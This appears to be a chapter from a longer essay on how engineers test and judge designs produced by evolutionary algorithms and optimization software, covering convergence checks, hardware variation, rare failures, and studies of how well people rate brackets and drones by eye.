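Recomputing a score on a finer mesh tests whether it settles. In many calculations, halving the size of the elements cuts the error to about a quarter. If successive halvings change the score by 8%, 2% and 0.5%, the remaining error is about 0.17%. If the score keeps falling steeply, as it can with checkerboards, the engineer shouldn't trust it. A moving design can be tested in the same way with a shorter time step. In the Euler example, halving the step roughly halves the energy gained per second while the gain is small, so a swimmer that relies on this error should slow down, while one that doesn't should keep its speed. The tester has to set the step independently of the design. In a later experiment with soft robots, the simulator used longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced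 tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction threw them upwards and drove them along.

A finer mesh or a shorter time step can't reveal missing physics. A second solver may, if its model includes the missing effect.

A failure on one new chip can prove that a design depends on its original device, but a success on one proves little. If 10% of all chips can't run a circuit, three randomly chosen chips will all run it 73% of the time. An engineer has to test 29 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Testing more chips on the same bench also can't show whether the design depends on the bench equipment. A circuit that needs the resistance of a particular oscilloscope will pass on every chip until somebody measures it with different equipment. Moving the test to another laboratory changes many conditions at once, so a failure there shows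 that the design depends on something in the original laboratory but doesn't identify the cause.

Simulated manufacturing errors exposed a weakness in another lens evolved by Gagné's group, this time for a camera. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) compared it with a lens that experts had designed in about 40 hours. Without manufacturing errors, the evolved lens was almost twice as good. The group then simulated 20 random copies of each lens, with small errors in the glass, thicknesses and alignment. The blur grew by an average of 300% for the experts' lens and 850% for the evolved one. By the group's calculations, 90% of copies would have a blur spot below 32 micrometres for the experts' lens and below 63 for the evolved one. The evolved lens lost its advantage because its score did not include manufacturing errors. Twenty simulated copies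 give only a rough estimate, and they vary only the errors the engineers listed. Conditions can also interact, so a test that changes one at a time can miss problems. With five conditions at three levels each, such a test covers only 11 of the 243 combinations.

Short tests nearly always miss rare failures. A circuit that fails once an hour on average has about a 0.14% chance of failing during a five-second test. If failures occur at random, once per 1,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour test still has a 37% chance of showing none. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours without a failure. Testing thirty copies for 100 hours each gives the same total, but it won't reveal that a part wears out after 200 hours.

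## Why did engineers doubt these designs, and how good is their judgement?

Engineers can't run long tests on every candidate design, so they first decide which ones are worth the effort, and they may reject an unfamiliar shape at that point. Their objections range from precise predictions of failure to a feeling that something looks wrong, and only some are specific enough to test.

### Who is on record

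Most of what is known about the early doubters comes from the people whose work they doubted. Beyer and Schwefel complained about opponents who mistook their method for blind trial and error. Thompson wrote in 1996 that many people had thought his tone detector impossible, but he named none of them. A year later, Davidson described the task as one that "appeared impossible for a human designer", which changed the doubt from one about what 100 cells can do to one about what people can design.

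Davidson's article of 15 November 1997 quotes two people by name. Peter Thomson, who was evolving arithmetic circuits at Napier University in Edinburgh, expected engineers in industry to distrust devices that nobody could explain. Inman Harvey, the head of Thompson's research centre at Sussex, asked who would guarantee an evolved part in a safety-critical system, and who could be sued if it failed. Both men worked in the field and were predicting how others would react, not rejecting a particular circuit.

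Little evidence survives that antenna experts rejected the ST5 design before anyone tested it. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), published before the launch, Jason Lohn divides electrical engineers into those who accept a "black box" as long as it works and those who have to understand what is inside. "Those are the people we can't really help," he said of the latter, but he named nobody, and his group had already measured its first prototypes by then. The Goddard team originally planned to give the evolved antennas only a small share of the signal, but it would probably have been as cautious with any untried component.

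Other specialists raised more precise doubts, which a calculation or a repeated experiment could check. Koiter and Skaloud warned in 1962 about structures whose buckling loads coincide, Robert Feldt distrusted his own near-perfect landing controllers in 1997, and Cheng, Kahng and colleagues challenged Google's chip floorplans in 2023.

*It's the Journey Not the Destination* (Vincalek, Walton and Evans, 2020) surveyed 23 people, mostly engineers and engineering students. Of the 18 who answered a question about whether they trusted designs from automated optimization, 13 expressed some doubt and 3 trusted the designs outright. Several wanted to check the results by hand or with a physical test. Even so, 12 people thought an algorithm could help in their own work.

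Vincalek and colleagues conclude that engineers will trust these algorithms only if they can see how a result came about. They cite a 2017 survey of 165 architects, 93% of whom wanted to understand the principles behind such an algorithm. But Vincalek and colleagues had few respondents of their own, some of whom knew the researchers professionally, and none had an actual design to judge. People's opinions of algorithms in general may not predict how they would treat a specific part, such as a bracket, that has passed its tests.

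### Which doubts say what to test?

An objection is most useful when the design breaks a rule that protects against variation, because the engineer can then test the design against that variation. A clock, for example, protects a digital circuit against changes in the delays of its parts. Those delays vary with temperature and from chip to chip, so a circuit without a clock needs to be tested at different temperatures and on different chips. Thompson's detector worked only within a range of about 10 °C. Lohn told Salon about a similar dependence in some experiments, where the researchers had accidentally powered their circuits through a faulty wire, and fixing the wire often stopped many of the most promising circuits from working.

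Breaking the rule doesn't prove a design is bad, since the design may meet the same need in another way. In the tone detector, for example, the high half of each wave forces the gates back to a fixed state, which serves part of a clock's function.

The objection that a design has no separate parts is mainly about how much testing it needs. Suppose a circuit has two modules with 20 on-off inputs each, and the modules don't affect each other. Testing every combination for each module takes 2 × 2²⁰ tests, or about 2.1 million. If any input can affect any part of the circuit, it takes 2⁴⁰ tests, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million tests a second, that is nearly 13 days instead of about two seconds. If the output also depends on earlier inputs, the number of tests rises much further. This is a good reason to test the whole design more thoroughly, but it doesn't show which conditions are likely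 to cause trouble.

Engineers' judgement can also be mistaken. A tangled design may contain familiar parts, like the ladder of inductors and capacitors that a language model found in one of the pixelated radio patterns. It may also contain parts that do very little. Lohn recalled that his group had accidentally cut out large portions of a circuit with minimal effect.

A missing safety margin is easier to check, because an engineer can increase the load until the part fails. A part's looks are a poor guide to its strength. Goddard's brackets for the balloon telescope generally held more than three times the load that the calculation predicted. But someone still has to choose the direction of the load. An engineer who worries that a technician might lean on a thin strut can treat that as a load case and test it by pushing the strut sideways.

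Testing a design cannot settle who is responsible for it. One respondent to the survey by Vincalek and colleagues asked who would be liable if an algorithm's design killed someone, almost the same question Harvey had asked 23 years earlier. A company can deal with this by making a named engineer responsible and recording the requirements and tests, as it should for conventional designs too.

Whether engineers need to understand a design to repair it depends on the object. A technician can replace a bent wire without knowing what each bend does, but a chip designer whose matching network works at the wrong frequency needs to know which tiles to change. Pierre Marchal, who led research on computer architecture at a Swiss institute, told Davidson that engineers could simply add the missing requirement to the fitness test and evolve a better solution. But the new solution may be quite different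 from the old one, and then the engineers have to repeat all the earlier tests.

The remaining complaint is that a design looks wrong. This doesn't show what to test until the doubter says what would fail. It may still reflect real experience, as McClelland suggests when he says that people spend a lifetime learning what looks right. Several experiments have measured how reliably people can judge a design by its looks.

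### Judging brackets by eye

In 2015, Burnap, Ren and colleagues, in *When Crowdsourcing Fails*, reported an experiment with eight brackets of different shapes but equal amounts of material. They asked 181 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate each bracket's strength from 1 to 5. The correct answers came from a finite element program. (They were really ratings of stiffness, since they measured how much each bracket deformed under the same load.)

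The crowd's average ratings were typically about one point off. The researchers then tried to identify experts statistically, by giving more weight to people whose ratings were consistent, but the error rose to about 1.3 points. They found five groups of people who agreed closely among themselves. One group was fairly accurate, with an error of 0.7 points. The other four were consistently wrong, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, so several people can agree that a bracket looks weak and all be mistaken.

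Engineering training helps people rate designs more accurately. In *Wisdom of Micro-Crowds in Evaluating Solutions to Esoteric Engineering Problems*, Gecer Ulu, Messersmith and colleagues gave the same brackets to 15 graduate students in mechanical engineering. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error of the students' average ratings was 0.197, compared with 0.339 for the online workers. The advantage may be smaller, because Burnap and colleagues' one-point error is only 0.25 on this scale. The difference is probably because they first stretched each person's ratings to fill the whole range.

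The students' accuracy varied widely. A combined estimate, which gave more weight to those who seemed more skilled, had an error of 0.173, about a sixth of the difference between the worst bracket and the best. It was more accurate than 14 of the 15 students. An engineer who wants a quick opinion on a strange bracket would therefore do better to ask several colleagues separately than to rely on one. Even so, the combined estimate was accurate enough to reject a very poor shape but much too coarse to choose between two good ones.

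Drawing a good structure is a different skill from rating one. *Improving topology optimization intuition through games* (Nobel-Jørgensen, Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues, 2016) describes the TopOpt Game, released in 2014. The player sees the loads and supports and paints a limited amount of material between them before time runs out. The program continually calculates the structure's compliance and shows a score, which is higher for stiffer structures. Colours show which areas are deforming most.

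The researchers analysed 6,962 games by 611 players on 20 levels. They divided each score by the best score any player had achieved on that level. Players averaged 0.38 in their first ten games, which corresponds to a structure about 2.6 times as flexible as the best player's. The average rose to 0.60 for games 70 to 80, then fell to 0.52 for games 90 to 100, although that last figure comes from only 84 games. A statistical model that allowed for differences between players gave a gain of 0.0024 per game, or about a quarter of the scale over 100 games.

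Nobel-Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from learning the controls or remembering a level. The scores also compare people with the best player, so they don't show how far anyone was from the computer's solution. Still, even with a live score to guide them, beginners usually ended up far from the best structure another person drew. A beginner's surprise at an optimized shape is therefore weak evidence against it.

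The researchers wanted to help people notice when a program is stuck at a local optimum, which was part of the reason for training their intuition. One level of the game is a problem with a known best answer that many optimization programs fail to find.

### Choosing a drone with and without its picture

The most direct evidence on odd-looking designs comes from Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*. They recruited 156 students at a US university, of whom 29 were drone hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. Each student had to choose the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16 that an AI system had generated. They judged every set from pictures alone, from performance figures alone, and from both. The best drone in each set had an unusual layout, such as propellers at a different height from the body. The table gives the share of choices that went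 to it:

| Drones in the set | Pictures only | Figures only | Both | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% | 6.3% |

With pictures alone, the students did much worse than random choice because they avoided the unusual drones. Five of the 16 drones in the largest set had a conventional layout, with symmetrical arms and all the propellers level with the body. Those five received 89% of the choices when people saw only pictures, 11% when they saw only numbers, and 46% when they saw both.

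The set of two gives the clearest result, because the odd drone was better on every measure that mattered. It could hover for 429 seconds instead of 212 and lift 50 kg instead of 27, and it cost $657 instead of $845. Of the 155 people who chose it from the figures alone, 55 switched to the conventional drone when they also saw the pictures.

In the larger sets, the best drone depends on how much each quality matters. Xu and colleagues scored the drones with a formula they adopted after collecting the data. It gave equal importance to hover time, maximum lift, maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, and cost, which nearly counts lift twice. The winner among the 16 hovered longest and lifted most, but cost $1,584. When given only the figures, 24% of people preferred a drone that cost $646 and hovered for 210 seconds, compared with the winner's 238. Xu and colleagues counted this choice as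 an error, although it seems sensible.

The instructions also warned that the drones might not work in real life, and asked people to consider factors the simulator had left out. Some suspicion of a top score is reasonable anyway, since a search tends to select overrated designs, but the suspicion is useful only if it leads to a check. One student thought that asymmetrical drones would cost more to maintain because they need specialized parts, which a workshop could check. Another ruled out asymmetrical drones because symmetry seemed important for hover time. The best of the eight drones was asymmetrical, and it hovered for 307 seconds, only two seconds less than the longest-hovering drone, which was symmetrical. A third student wrote of the drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life", and gave no reason that anyone could test.

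All the participants were students, so the results may not hold for experienced drone designers. The figures all came from a simulator, and nobody flew the drones.

### Trusting a design too much

The experiment treated the simulator as correct and included no drones with false scores, so the only mistake it could detect was rejecting a good drone. If a fault in the simulator had produced one of the best scores, the people who saw only numbers would probably have chosen that drone too. A picture might have revealed the problem, as it did with the solar panels that hung in mid-air. Xu and colleagues suggest that design software should show the numbers first and the pictures afterwards. This order would keep engineers from dismissing an odd shape at once, and still give them a chance to notice something the simulator had missed.

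People can trust the same kind of software too much or too little. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) summarizes experiments on algorithmic advice outside engineering. In a 2015 study, people avoided algorithms after seeing them make an error. In a 2019 study, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. An engineer might trust a program too much until its first visible failure and too little afterwards, though neither study tested this with engineering designs.

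In the survey by Vincalek and colleagues, one engineer warned against "blind" trust in automated optimization, and another feared that such tools had "disengaged the brains of engineers". The GE bracket contest partly supports these worries, since some entrants had clearly never calculated the stresses.

An organic look can mislead in the same way as a strange one. *TopoStyle* (2026) notes that many people now see the branching, skeletal forms of optimized parts as a style associated with high performance. It presents a tool that lets designers adjust both the performance and the look of such parts. Adjusting the look is reasonable for a chair or a lamp, where appearance is part of the purpose, but once designers can produce the look on demand, it no longer shows that anybody optimized the part.

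### Does anyone have to understand the design?

Thompson and Layzell thought engineers could use a circuit without fully understanding it. To many people, understanding a system means being able to say what each part does, but an evolved circuit may have no parts with distinct functions. Thompson and Layzell proposed asking narrower questions about whether the circuit is suitable for its job. One such question was whether the tone detector might fail suddenly after long use, and their partial analysis was enough to show that this was very unlikely.

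For critical uses, they suggested surrounding such a circuit with a simpler mechanism that detects failures and resets the circuit to a safe state. Engineers could verify this mechanism thoroughly. But when the tone detector is wrong, its output is a steady voltage that would be correct for the other tone, so the mechanism could detect the error only if it had its own way to distinguish the tones.

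Engineers who certify equipment often take the opposing view, because tests can't cover every condition. According to Davidson, both Harvey and Marchal expected exhaustive testing to ensure the safety of evolved chips. They argued that if a chip works under all likely combinations of inputs and surroundings, its inner workings don't matter. But even a conventional circuit that divides one 32-bit number by another can receive 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, different pairs of numbers. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

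Marchal defended evolved circuits by pointing out that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, which is why the error in Intel's Pentium chip came to light only a year after production began. Conventional design doesn't guarantee a chip without errors, but Intel's engineers could trace this one, which affected division, to missing entries in a table and correct them without redesigning the rest of the chip.

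Engineers who understand a design can also apply a test result to conditions they haven't tested. If they know that a beam's deflection is proportional to its load, they can measure the deflection at one load and calculate it for many others. Thompson and Layzell never found what sets the tone detector's timing, so nobody can calculate how ten years of use would affect it.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both predicting what a design will do and explaining how it does it. Reliable prediction matters more for safety, and engineers can predict how the ST5 antenna will behave without explaining each bend. They can neither predict nor explain the tone detector's timing. That circuit could be acceptable in a toy, where a wrong answer does little harm, but a medical device would need either an explanation of the timing or an independent check on every output.
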